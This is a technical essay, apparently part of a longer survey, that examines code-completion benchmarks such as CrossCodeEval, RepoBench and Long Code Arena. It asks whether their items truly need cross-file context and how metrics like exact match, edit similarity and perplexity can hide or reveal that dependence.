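Ding and colleagues wanted items that no model could complete from the current file alone. They first replace each import from the same project with an empty class of the same name. A static checker, which analyses code without running it, then reports the places where the file uses something that the class no longer contains.

Suppose the billing file imported the whole `rounding` module:

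```python
# from ledger import rounding        (original import)
class rounding: pass                 # empty replacement

# ... later in the file:
    invoice.total = rounding.to_cents(subtotal + tax)
    # error: class 'rounding' has no 'to_cents' member
```

The error marks `to_cents` as a name that only another file defines. Ding and colleagues then start the gap at a random point earlier on the same line, and the model has to complete the statement from there.

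In Python they collected only errors about missing members. The original version of the billing file would not produce one, because it imports `to_cents` by name and calls it directly. This restriction makes the benchmark harder than RepoBench, because the import line usually does not mention the members it selects. The model can infer from `from ledger import rounding` that the project has a rounding module, but not what its functions are called.

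If a file uses the same missing name several times, the benchmark keeps only the first use, so the model cannot copy an earlier call. Ding and colleagues also discarded duplicate targets, very short and very long targets, and targets that appear word for word in another file of the repository. The last rule prevents exact copying, but a model can still adapt a similar line. In the paper's own illustration of retrieval, however, the target line `SCF.Transaction(mydb, acc_no, amount)` appears unchanged in a second file, so either the example predates the filtering or the filter missed it.

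As a final filter, they gave the remaining prompts to StarCoderBase-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, and removed the items it completed exactly, which were fewer than 10 percent. The finished benchmark has about 10,000 items in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#, including 2,665 in Python.

### Do the items strictly require other files?

Ding and colleagues write that their benchmark "strictly requires cross-file context" for a correct completion. Their Python exact-match (EM) scores contradict this. In the table, "retrieval" means adding code that resembles the last ten lines before the gap. "Reference-guided" retrieval also includes the correct answer in the search query, which no real tool could do, to estimate how much improved retrieval might help.

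| Model | In-file only | With retrieval | With reference-guided retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 2.70 | 6.98 | 9.64 |
| StarCoderBase-1B (used as the filter) | 0.19 | 8.18 | 12.83 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 4.77 | 11.74 | 16.66 |
| StarCoderBase-7B | 6.75 | 13.28 | 18.95 |
| StarCoder-15.5B | 8.82 | 15.72 | 21.01 |

StarCoder-15.5B completed 235 of the 2,665 items from the current file alone. A checker reports a name as undefined when it cannot find a definition, but a model can guess the name from a comment, a class name or common naming conventions. In the paper's opening example, a test needs to call `camel_to_snake` on a class named `CaseConverter`, and the test's name mentions converting camel to snake. Without the other file, CodeGen-2B wrote `convert_camel_to_snake`, which has one extra word. A model with slightly different naming patterns would have got it right.

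The filter could not prevent this, because it removed only the items that one small model solved. StarCoderBase-3B, from the same family, solved about 127 items that the 1B filter model had failed. Even CodeGen-350M, with a third of the filter model's parameters, solved 72.

Filtering also exaggerates the gain from retrieval for the model used to filter. StarCoderBase-1B appears to improve 43-fold with retrieval, from 0.19 to 8.18, because the filter had removed nearly all the examples it could complete from the current file alone. StarCoder-15.5B improved 1.8-fold. The distortion is probably weaker for other StarCoder models, but it may still affect them if they make some of the same predictions as the 1B model.

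Six of the paper's authors also checked a sample of 100 Python items by hand. They judged that 2 percent were predictable from the current file and another 9.5 percent were possibly predictable, though perhaps not word for word. StarCoder's 8.82 percent falls between the strict estimate of 2 percent and the generous estimate of 11.5 percent.

So "strictly" is too strong, but most of the items are hard to guess. This alone does not prove that they test a cross-file dependency. StarCoder failed 79 percent of the items even with reference-guided retrieval, and an item that a model fails both with and without retrieved code provides no evidence either way. The retrieved code may have lacked the definition, or the model may have been unable to use it.

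Later tests showed that better retrieval could fix many of the failures. *CARET* compared retrieval methods on 2,124 Python items from the benchmark, using models that saw only the code before the gap. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had an EM of 9.46 without cross-file code and 17.98 with a simple text search. It reached 38.23 with DraCo, which traces data flow through the program to find definitions, and 39.17 with CodeRAG, which combines several search methods. The net gain of 29.7 points far exceeds any gain by Codex on RepoBench. Apart from chance changes, it means that cross-file code turned a wrong completion into a correct one on at least 29.7% of items for this model.

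Ding and colleagues also published item-by-item counts, but these look wrong. By their count, StarCoder completed 235 Python items without cross-file code, but only 43 of those when retrieval was added. If its successes in the two runs were unrelated, about 37 would overlap by chance. The same model's successes on the same lines should overlap much more, as they did for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on RepoBench, where it kept 645 of 771. The Python counts for the other three models are just as close to chance. The analysis may have paired the wrong items between runs.

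### Newer models and code after the gap

StarCoder's 8.82 dates from 2023, but newer models do not necessarily score higher when given no cross-file code. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) measured EM on CrossCodeEval without retrieval for five models. The two oldest did best, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with 10.43 and StarCoder2-7B with 7.85. Of the three newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 3.05, Seed-Coder-8B 2.79 and Qwen3.5-9B 2.43.

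The three lowest scorers were probably poorly prepared for this style of completion, according to the study, which left them out of its CrossCodeEval experiments for that reason. Qwen3.5-9B's low score therefore does not show that it is worse at guessing names than a model from 2023. If a model fails because it answers in the wrong form, retrieved examples may help by showing it the right form, and the gain would look like use of a cross-file dependency.

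The format of the answer can greatly affect a model's score. In *From Completion to Editing* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B, a general chat model, scored 14.6 on CrossCodeEval when asked in words to fill the gap, and 42.7 when it answered with a search-and-replace edit. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, a much larger model specialised in code, scored 56.1 with ordinary fill-in-the-middle completion and 62.9 with the edit format. These scores are far above StarCoder's, but a single score does not measure how many of the completions needed another file.

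Fill-in-the-middle completion also weakens one of the benchmark's main safeguards. Ding and colleagues kept only the first use of each missing name, so that the code before the gap would contain no earlier call. But the code after the gap can contain later calls to the same function, and a model given that code can copy the name from it. The 1B filter does not help, because the 1B model was given only the code before the gap.

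Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *R2C2-Coder*, gave models the whole current file, including the code after the gap. Their in-file-only EM for a 7-billion-parameter StarCoder is several times what Ding and colleagues reported for StarCoderBase-7B:

| In-file context | Python | Java | TypeScript | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code before the gap (Ding and colleagues) | 6.75 | 8.74 | 5.13 | 4.86 |
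| Whole current file (Deng and colleagues) | 24.3 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 44.7 |

The code after the gap probably explains much of this difference, though not necessarily all of it. In Python, the second study reported higher EM but lower edit similarity, which suggests that the two groups also processed the models' output differently. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's Python scores also suggest this, with 25.9 in Deng and colleagues' study and 9.46 in the *CARET* runs that withheld the code after the gap.

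When StarCoder could see the whole file around the gap, adding the kind of retrieval that Ding and colleagues used raised its Python exact-match score by only 2.7 points, to 27.0. An item that depends on another file in a next-line test can therefore hardly depend on it in a fill-in-the-middle test. A current model's CrossCodeEval score is hard to interpret without a second run that gives the model only the file being completed, with the same prompt format and the same code after the gap.

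Using repositories that were new in 2023 was another safeguard, but any model trained since then may have seen them. By 2026, 728 of the 2,665 Python items pointed to repositories or versions that were no longer public.

### Cross-file is not the same as distant

The organisation of the repository determines whether a dependency is cross-file, but its distance from the target line depends on the layout of the prompt. If the definition of `to_cents` comes from another file but sits directly above `close_invoice` in the prompt, it is cross-file and close. If it is at the top of the 600-line billing file instead, it is in-file and distant.

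The prompts in both benchmarks are short by current standards:

| Python test | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | 939 on average, plus at most 512 of retrieved code |
| RepoBench-C, shorter version | 1,035 on average, at most 1,925 |
| RepoBench-C, longer version | 3,967 on average, at most 7,685 |
| RepoBench-P, as run with Codex | at most 6,400 |
| RepoBench, as run by Dai and colleagues | 1,121 on average |

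A typical CrossCodeEval prompt with retrieved code is under 1,500 tokens long, less than half the median Python prompt in LCC. Before retrieval, prompts average under 1,000 tokens for Java and TypeScript and 584 for C#. Most of these prompts could fit whole in a context window of a few thousand tokens. Success on them can show that a model uses code from another file, but not that it can find a definition among tens of thousands of tokens.

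RepoBench-P offers the best evidence on distance, because Liu and colleagues moved the gold snippet while keeping the rest of the design the same. When the snippet came last, it sat directly before the in-file context. When it came first, random snippets separated it from that context, and it could begin up to 6,400 tokens before the target line. In Python, Codex scored 31.35 with the gold snippet last and 31.07 with it first. In Java, it scored 32.37 with the snippet last and 32.48 with it first. Differences this small could easily be chance.

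Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that placement matters, because Codex scored 1.1 points higher in Python and 0.2 higher in Java when the snippets UniXcoder ranked most relevant came last. Those snippets were selected for their resemblance to the last few lines and may have been useful for copying.

Comparison with random snippets alone better shows the effect of the gold snippet itself. Even at the far end of the prompt, the gold snippet raised Python EM from 28.06 to 31.07. Codex could apparently use a definition several thousand tokens away about as well as one close by, but the definition produced a net gain of only about 3 correct lines in 100.

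## What the extra context contributes

On RepoBench, Codex did about as well with snippets that merely resembled the code before the target line as with the snippet that defined what the line used. Even random snippets raised its Python score by 1.3 points. A gain from a longer prompt therefore does not prove that the model used a definition.

Suppose a model completes `invoice.total = to_cents(subtotal + tax)` only after an experimenter adds other files from the billing project to the prompt. One of those files, `ledger/rounding.py`, defines `to_cents`. Another, `billing/quotes.py`, contains the line `quote.total = to_cents(subtotal + tax)`, which the model can adapt. The files also show the project's style, such as storing a total on the object instead of returning it. Knowing the style would not give the model the name `to_cents`, but it could raise EM by correcting small slips in many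 other lines.

The three explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the context or the kind of target line:

| Test | If the definition matters | If similar code matters | If general style matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target lines that use nothing from other files | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Only signatures from other files | Most of the gain remains | Little remains | Little remains |
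| Random files from the same project | Little remains | Little remains | Most of the gain remains |
| Files that resemble the current one but define nothing it uses | No gain | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain remains |

The second row assumes that a caller usually needs only a function's signature (its name and parameters) and not the code inside it.

### Long Code Arena's six kinds of line

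*Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) sorts target lines by where the project declares the functions and classes they use. Its project-level completion task uses Python files of 200 to 2,000 lines that developers added to a project after January 1, 2022. Each file is paired with a copy of the project from just before the file was added, so the prompt cannot include tests or callers written later. The model gets selected project files and the part of the current file before the target line, and must write the target line.

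The table gives EM for CodeLlama-7B, a model from 2023, on the benchmark's "large" set, where each project has between 192,000 and 768,000 characters of Python:

| Category | What the line uses | Lines | Current file only | With project code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| committed | Something declared in another file from the same commit | 1,322 | 39 | 55 | 16 |
| inproject | Something declared elsewhere in the project | 2,595 | 29 | 44 | 15 |
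| infile | Something declared in the current file | 2,691 | 36 | 46 | 10 |
| common | A function with a very common name, such as `main` or `get` | 693 | 34 | 46 | 12 |
| non-informative | Imports, comments, prints, declarations, very short or very long lines | 1,019 | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| random | None of the above | 1,311 | 44 | 54 | 10 |

A line that fits several categories goes into the one listed first in the table. An infile line therefore uses no function or class that the classification traced to another file. In the billing file, the `to_cents` line is inproject, a later call to `close_invoice` is infile, and `return invoice.total` is random. The infile label does not record the distance to the declaration, which may be 3 or 1,500 lines before the target, or after it, where the model cannot read it.

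Inproject lines gained more than random lines, but random lines still gained 10 points. They should not have improved if the needed definition explained the gain. Some random lines may use a constant or an attribute from another file, which the categories do not track, but that is unlikely to explain most of their gain.

The committed lines are a stronger test. The copy of the project predates the commit, so it does not contain the declarations these lines use, yet they gained as much as the inproject lines. A new group of files may follow the pattern of an older group, which the model can adapt. The test is imperfect, because a committed line may also use something from the older files. Results from the other sets are also mixed. In the largest projects, committed lines gained 10 points and inproject lines 9, but in medium-sized projects the gains were 4 and 17.

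### Why infile lines improve

Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, tested small open models on the large set. Their short prompt contains only the current file, up to 4,096 tokens, and their long prompt contains up to 16,384 tokens of project files followed by the current file. With the long prompt, the EM score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a 2024 model, rose from 27.2 to 48.5 on inproject lines and from 34.3 to 49.7 on infile lines.

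The second gain is 15.4 points, or 72 percent of the first. Other files cannot supply the declaration that puts a line in the infile category, so most of this gain probably comes from similar code or style. If inproject lines benefit equally from similar code and style, the definitions account for only the remaining 6 points or so of the first gain. For the other models in the comparison, this remainder was between 4 and 8 points. The estimate is rough because the model may have more code to copy for inproject lines, such as earlier calls to the same function in other files.

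The longer prompt could also have helped by restoring part of the current file. At ten tokens a line, 4,096 tokens hold about 400 lines, and the files are up to 2,000 lines long. For a target on line 1,000, the short limit would cut the first 600 lines, including the imports, while the long limit would keep them.

Two results from the paper's appendix suggest that this hardly matters. In one, Sapronov and Glukhov trained OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on files preceded by random tokens and tested it on similar prompts. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, these prompts restore the part of the current file missing from the short prompt but add no useful project code. EM on infile lines was 33.1, compared with 32.6 for the short prompt, and EM on inproject lines was 26.0 with both.

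The other setup kept the 4,096-token limit and filled any space left by the current file with project code. Prompts over the limit are cut from the beginning, which removes project code before in-file code, so the amount of in-file code stays the same. The score of an OpenCoder version trained on project files rose from 26.2 to 37.0 on inproject lines and from 33.1 to 38.7 on infile lines, with no extra code from the current file. CodeLlama also gained 10 points on infile lines with no stated 4K limit on the file-only prompt.

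The random-token result is also evidence about distant dependencies within a file. Restoring everything more than 4,096 tokens back raised this model's score by half a point at most, even on lines that use something declared in the same file. However, the cut affects only targets deep inside long files, and the paper does not report how many such targets there are.

### Replacing the project code

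Sapronov and Glukhov order the Python files in their long prompts by distance from the current file in the project's folders, with the nearest one last, directly above the current file. Among equally near files, the one that shares the most lines with the current file goes closest to it. In the billing project, `billing/credit_notes.py` would probably end up right above `billing/invoices.py`. This order is sensible for a completion tool, but it puts the code easiest to copy close to the target.

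They also trained a separate copy of OpenCoder on each of many other kinds of context and tested it on the same kind. Nearly all of these models scored about 26 on inproject lines and 33 on infile lines with the current file alone, so their scores with added context are roughly comparable:

| Context before the current file, up to 16,384 tokens in all | inproject EM | infile EM |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 26.0 | 33.1 |
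| The least similar Python files | 26.7 | 33.4 |
| Comments and documentation text from nearby files | 26.9 | 33.2 |
| Function and class declarations from nearby files | 28.2 | 34.4 |
| Random Python files from the project | 31.9 | 35.3 |
| Nearby files with half their lines deleted at random | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Nearby files, with the nearest one first | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| Nearby files, with the nearest one last | 48.8 | 47.6 |
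| The most similar Python files | 51.8 | 50.1 |
| Nearby files with pieces of the current file mixed in | 82.9 | 81.6 |

The project's general coding style explains little of the gain here. Random Python files from the same project would show its conventions nearly as well as nearby files, yet they added only about 6 points on inproject lines and 2 on infile lines. The least similar files added less than a point.

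Declarations did little better, adding only about 2 points on inproject lines even though they contain the names of the nearby functions and classes. The full text of the nearby files added nearly 23. When half the lines were deleted at random, the context lost about half its declarations but still scored 10 points higher than the declarations alone. The model evidently relied on the code inside functions.

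The results best fit the explanation that extra context helps by supplying similar code. The files ranked most similar to the current file, based only on shared lines, gave the highest scores apart from the deliberate leak. These scores may be inflated, though, because the ranking appears to use the whole current file, including the target line and everything after it, which a real completion tool would not have.

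The leaked pieces show how well a small model can copy from a long prompt. In a harder version, the researchers also replaced about 15 percent of the context's tokens with random ones. A ten-token line would stay intact only about one time in five, but EM on inproject lines was still 65.5. So the model was adapting damaged copies as well as repeating intact ones.

Moving the nearest file to the beginning of the project code lowered scores by 5.6 points on inproject lines and 3.6 on infile lines. The greater distance may be part of the reason, but so may truncation, because prompts over the token limit are cut from the beginning, where that file now is. With the normal order, 4,096-token prompts already produced almost half of the full inproject gain. A score from a 16,384-token prompt can therefore depend heavily on code within the last 4,096 tokens.

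The model's context at test time mattered much more than its training data. The copy trained on random tokens scored 44.5 and 45.1 when tested with nearby files, only a few points below the copy trained on nearby files. Sapronov and Glukhov conclude that adapting the model to longer inputs produced most of the improvement from training. Their conclusion does not address which project code the model uses.

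Bogomolov and colleagues compared types of context by perplexity, which falls towards 1 as a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. CodeLlama-7B's perplexity on medium-sized projects was 1.849 with the current file alone. Adding 12,000 tokens of Python in no particular order lowered it to 1.677. Placing imported files closest to the current file, which should favour the needed definitions, lowered it only slightly further, to 1.666. Placing files from nearby in the folder tree closest lowered it to 1.601.

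Unsorted files gave about 70 percent of the full improvement in that comparison, more than random files did in the later study. The projects in the earlier comparison are smaller, so 12,000 tokens cover between a fifth and three quarters of their Python code, and an unsorted selection often includes something useful. Perplexity also covers the whole file, including repetitive parts such as licence notices, not just lines that use project code.

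### Signatures and function bodies

A 2024 study of CrossCodeEval seems to contradict the poor result for declarations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Context Pruning*, gave models the current file on both sides of the gap, together with code from the rest of the repository. They first removed code outside functions and classes from the other files, then removed the function bodies as well. These are the EM scores on 2,655 Python items:

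| Code from other files | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | StarCoder2-3B | StarCoder2-7B | CodeGemma-2B | CodeGemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 20.6 | 30.6 |
| Functions and classes, with bodies | 36.2 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 29.3 | 39.6 |
| Function bodies removed | 34.7 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 38.3 |
| Bodies kept only in directly imported files | 36.9 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 28.9 | 39.2 |
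| Bodies also kept for the ten most similar functions | 40.3 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 42.6 |

Removing the function bodies lowered five models' scores by 0.7 to 3.2 points, so they kept 72 to 92 percent of the gain from other files. (A sixth model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, did far worse with long prompts than with none of the extra code, so its results are of little use here.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that the implementations of most functions in other files have minimal impact and that their headers are enough.

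The two prompts in this comparison did not contain the same files. Whole repositories exceeded 50,000 tokens, but the models' limits were about 16,000 tokens, or 8,000 for CodeGemma, so the beginning of longer prompts was cut off. Removing function bodies made room for signatures from more files. The small loss shows that, in a limited prompt, signatures from many files can be nearly as useful as complete functions from fewer files. Removing the bodies might have caused a larger loss if both prompts had contained the same files.

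The last row of the table shows that although most function bodies were dispensable, those of similar functions were useful. Restoring the bodies of just ten functions, chosen for their resemblance to the code around the gap, raised EM by 2.9 to 4.2 points. Some of the ten may have been functions that the target lines call, so the gain could come from both the similar code and the definitions of called functions.

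The two studies probably reach different conclusions about signatures because their target lines differ. CrossCodeEval's filters against copying leave many items where the model mainly needs a name, which a signature supplies. Long Code Arena has no rule against targets that appear elsewhere in the project, so function bodies give the model more to copy.

Zhang and colleagues also added files to the context by import relation. Directly imported files, which should contain most of the definitions that CrossCodeEval targets need, raised EM by 3.7 to 5.5 points across the five models. Adding the files that those files import, up to three steps further, raised it by at most another 1.5 points. The rest of the repository added another 2 to 4 points, though the current file imports hardly any of that code, even indirectly. If the import analysis was accurate, roughly 30 to 45 percent of the total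 gain came from something other than the needed definitions, even though the benchmark was built around those definitions.

### How many retrieved pieces help

Averages over whole prompts do not show which pieces of code helped. Li and colleagues added retrieved pieces to the in-file context one at a time. They called a piece helpful if it improved the log-likelihood of the target by more than 10 percent, and harmful if it worsened it by more than 5 percent. They tested StarCoderBase-3B on RepoEval, a 2023 benchmark of Python repositories, using the part where the target is a call to a project function. Each item came with the ten pieces most similar to the code before the gap.

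Of these pieces, 15 percent helped, 5.6 percent were harmful, and the remaining 79 percent or so were neutral. Only about half of the items had any helpful piece, usually one or two out of ten, and a fifth had at least one harmful piece. Removing all the neutral pieces changed EM from 47.27 to 47.02, and removing only the harmful ones raised it to 49.96. Labeling the pieces requires knowing the correct answer, so 49.96 is a target for retrieval tools and not a result they could achieve unaided. A helpful piece may contain the definition or an old call to it, and the labels do not distinguish the two.

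Testing pieces one at a time can also miss those that help only together. To complete a method call on an object named `book`, a model may need one piece showing that `book` is a `Ledger` and another listing the methods of `Ledger`. Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoShapley*, address this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a piece's contribution over all combinations of the others:

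$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *D* is the set of *K* retrieved pieces, *S* is a selection that leaves out piece *i*, and *v(S)* is the improvement in the target's log-likelihood when the prompt contains *S*. Ten pieces have 1,024 possible selections, too many to run for every item, so Huo and colleagues estimated *v* from the effects of single pieces. This estimate misses the `Ledger` pair because each of its pieces scores about zero alone, so they also ran the model on a small number of actual selections and kept the best.

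A StarCoderBase-1B model trained to choose pieces in this way scored 53.62 EM on RepoEval's function-call items, compared with 48.46 when its training labels came from single pieces. On ordinary lines it scored 61.34, but 38.50 without the check on actual selections. The benefit thus depended heavily on trying pieces together, and more pieces can matter than the 15 percent that helped alone.

Some completions are correct only with a given kind of context, or only without it. Besides the counts for method signatures given earlier, *Deep Learning-based Code Completion*, published in January 2025, reports them for other kinds of context, using small models that complete one or two statements in a Java method. Each row shows percentages of the completions that at least one of the two models got right:

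| Added context | Correct only with it | Correct only without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures of calling and called methods | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| Signatures of other methods in the class | 11.6 | 9.4 |
| The most similar method in the training data | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| All three | 18.5 | 9.8 |
| Text of a related issue report | 8.9 | 8.4 |

The issue text had almost no net effect, but the outcome still differed on 17 percent of completions. *Deep Learning-based Code Completion* trained a separate model for each kind of context, and two such models will disagree on some items whatever their context contains. Much of the 13.6 percent for method signatures may therefore come from this disagreement rather than from the signatures.

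Adding the similar method raised the share of correct predictions from 30.58 to 32.68 percent, while adding the signatures of calling and called methods raised it to 32.46 percent. The signatures excluded any method called in the hidden statements, to avoid giving away the answer, so their benefit is not evidence that the model looked up the definition it needed. Adding both contexts raised the share to 33.35 percent. This gain is about 70 percent of the sum of the two separate gains, so the contexts partly helped with the same completions.

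Gu, Jiang and Li (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, found on two benchmarks that retrieved similar code often added noise and lowered results by up to 15 percent, while surrounding code and information about available functions improved them. Their task was to generate code from a request. A similar function may be less useful there than in completion, where the code just before the gap already shows which pattern the developer is following.

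*Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on lines that call a function from another file and passages that resemble code in another file, so every target is linked to cross-file code. aiXcoder-7B, a model from 2024, averaged 60.4 EM with the cross-file code. With only the current file, including the code after the gap, it averaged 46.1, or 76 percent of that score.

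The researchers then trained the model on 120,000 similar examples to make better use of other files. Its score rose by 7.6 points to 68.0, and they attribute this gain to better use of cross-file code. But its score also rose by 7.0 points, to 53.1, on a version of the test with all the cross-file code removed. Most of the improvement therefore did not require other files, and may reflect practice with this kind of target or better use of the current file.

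## How scoring hides or shows dependence on distant code

Many long-context papers report code completion results only as edit similarity (ES), which gives partial credit. That credit can make a missed dependency almost invisible. A common formula is

$$\text{ES}(p, r) = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(p, r)}{\max(|p|, |r|)}\right)$$

where *p* is the prediction, *r* is the reference, and the bars give a string's length in characters. Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Some evaluation programs count matching characters instead, which gives slightly different numbers.

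### One dependency, four predictions

The target line in the invented billing file, `invoice.total = to_cents(subtotal + tax)`, is 40 characters long. Suppose a model misses the import and writes `invoice.total = round(subtotal + tax)`. Turning `round` into `to_cents` takes six edits, so the prediction's ES is 100 × (1 − 6/40) = 85, but the program would store a total of 12.34 as 12 instead of 1,234 cents. Any wrong name of up to eight characters would score at least 80, even with no letters in common with `to_cents`.

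Ding and colleagues also score CrossCodeEval by identifier match, which compares only the names in the predicted and reference lines. They list the names in order and report how often the lists are identical (identifier EM). They also report an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted names that are right with the share of reference names the model found. In the `round` version, four of the five names are right, so its F1 is 80.

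Here are the scores for that prediction and three others, all of which find the dependency:

| Code after `invoice.total =` | Correct? | EM | ES | Identifier EM | Identifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `round(subtotal + tax)` | No | Fail | 85 | Fail | 80 |
| `to_cents(amount=subtotal + tax)` | Yes | Fail | 85 | Fail | 91 |
| `to_cents(subtotal+tax)` | Yes | Fail | 95 | Pass | 100 |
| `to_cents(subtotal - tax)` | No | Fail | 98 | Pass | 100 |

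The version with `amount=` is correct, and it is good evidence that the model read the definition, because the parameter is named `amount` there. But it fails exact match (EM) and gets the same ES as the version that missed the dependency. Identifier match ignores operators, so it accepts the line that subtracts the tax. This is a serious fault when testing correctness but a minor one when testing whether the model found `to_cents`. An experimenter who knows which name depends on distant code can check whether the prediction contains that name.

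*Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from RepoBench. In the first, the prediction and the reference filter a list in the same way but use different names for the loop variable, `ip` and `image_path`. The prediction fails EM and has an ES of 85. In the second, the model gives a neural network layer the wrong input size, confusing 64 with 176, but gets an ES of 98.

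### How edit similarity compresses differences

Given only the current file, StarCoder-15.5B scored 8.82 in EM and 61.08 in ES on CrossCodeEval's Python items. Since every exact match has an ES of 100, the other completions must have averaged about 57 in ES. Turning an average failure into an exact match therefore adds 100 points to an item's EM but only about 43 to its ES.

Retrieval raised StarCoder's EM by 78 percent, to 15.72, and its ES by 9 percent, to 66.28. In TypeScript, EM rose from 6.35 to 8.31 while ES fell from 51.22 to 44.87, so a reader who saw only ES would have concluded that retrieval did harm.

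Ding and colleagues' Python results for CodeGen2.5-7B, another 2023 model, include identifier match:

| Context | EM | ES | Identifier EM | Identifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 7.73 | 59.34 | 14.26 | 46.02 |
| With retrieval | 14.52 | 64.40 | 22.96 | 53.68 |
| With reference-guided retrieval | 19.17 | 67.46 | 28.33 | 57.95 |

With retrieval, identifier EM rose by 8.7 points and EM by 6.8, so some completions gained the right names without matching the reference exactly. The first row is further evidence that some items do not require other files, since CodeGen2.5 got all the names right on 14 percent of items without seeing any other files. Only about half of these completions count as correct under EM.

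Bai and colleagues found that LongBench's code tasks, which they score by ES, do not separate strong and weak models well. Compression may be part of the reason, but the scores would also be close if both kinds of model could predict most lines from nearby code. ES alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Gains from local focus and from the form of the answer

*Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (October 2025) shows how a score on a long-context benchmark can rise for reasons other than the use of distant code. Its training method estimates which prompt tokens matter little to the prediction, then weakens them before each training step. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on LongBench-E from 48.61 to 50.92.

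Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from code completion, where ES rose from 57.26 to 65.64. None of the other four task groups gained more than 1.6 points. If better focus on local context produced the code gain, as the paper suggests, then most of the improvement in a long-context average came from better use of nearby code. The paper did not test this explanation by rerunning the code tasks with only the nearby context.

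The 263 code-completion examples in the training data may also have helped. According to the paper, ES penalises answers that continue past the target line, so a model can score higher by stopping sooner.

The form of the answer matters on these tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which continues text, scored 69.32 on code, while GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored 61.25. Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, scored 29.18. In one item the reference was `if self.interface == 'all':`. GPT-4o wrote `if self.interface.lower() == 'all':` and added several more lines. Earlier code in the prompt had already converted `self.interface` to lower case, so the two conditions were equivalent. GPT-4o's answer would still fail EM, and the paper reports that the extra lines lowered its ES score.

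### Running the tests

Scoring code by running tests avoids most problems caused by differences in wording. Liang and colleagues built REPOCOD from 980 functions in 11 popular Python projects. For each function, they delete the body and give the model the signature, the documentation and some code from the project. They then insert the model's version into the project and run the developers' own tests.

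To find the relevant tests, they replaced each function with a statement that always fails and noted which tests stopped passing. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all of those tests, 313 on average. The same method would work for a single target line, where a test is useful only if it runs that line.

Suppose a test of the billing file uses a subtotal of 10.00 and a tax of 2.34 and expects 1,234. The version with `amount=` and the one without spaces both pass. The versions that call `round` or subtract the tax fail. But `int(round((subtotal + tax) * 100))` also passes, because it repeats the body of `to_cents` without calling it. A model could write that line without the import in its context and get full credit.

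REPOCOD's results show that a model can pass a task without being given the code that the original solution used. In 573 of the 980 functions, the original solution calls other functions from the project. Liang and colleagues grouped these 573 tasks by how many of the called functions were among the ten that their retrieval tool supplied. GPT-4o passed 35.71 percent of the tasks when all of the called functions were supplied and 14.61 percent when none were.

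The published percentages correspond to GPT-4o passing 35 of the 98 tasks whose prompts contained all the called functions and 58 of the 397 whose prompts contained none. Those 58 are more than half of its 106 passes on functions that call project code. The projects may have been in its training data, since they include well-known ones such as scikit-learn. It may also have written the missing logic itself or adapted similar code.

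The higher pass rate with every called function supplied doesn't show that supplying them helped, because the two groups contain different tasks. Functions whose dependencies are easy to retrieve may also be easier to write. A fair comparison would run the same tasks with and without the called functions. Liang and colleagues did run all the tasks with three kinds of context. GPT-4o passed 27.35 percent with keyword retrieval, 27.04 percent with retrieval by meaning and 26.84 percent with only the current file. Of the roughly 265 tasks it passed in each setting, more than 150 were tasks it passed in all three.

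These are 2024 models, and newer ones should pass more of the tasks. A higher pass rate would not show where the information came from, because newer models also have more learned knowledge.

### Why averages over tokens hide distant code

Perplexity avoids the problem of wording in a different way. The model does not write anything. The experimenter records the probability it assigns to each token of the real text, and computes

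$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

for a text of *n* tokens, where $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $x_i$. Lower is better.

This average weights every token equally. Suppose 10 tokens in a file of 1,000 depend on distant code. Two models predict the other 990 equally well, with an average log-probability of −0.5. One model gives each of the 10 tokens a probability of 0.90, and the other gives each 0.05. The models' perplexities are 1.1 and 20 on those 10 tokens, but 1.64 and 1.69 over the whole file. The weaker model could close the whole-file gap by giving each of the other 990 tokens a probability about 3 percent higher.

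*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same dilution in real text. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens depended strongly on long context. Models' ordinary perplexity on the reports correlated only weakly (−0.11) with their LongBench scores. A useful measure would have a strong negative correlation, since better models should have lower perplexity.

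*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context available to three models lowered perplexity on more than 40 percent of tokens in almost every setting. This is still compatible with a large benefit to only a few tokens, because the figure counts every decrease, however small. Perplexity also rose on many other tokens.

### LongPPL

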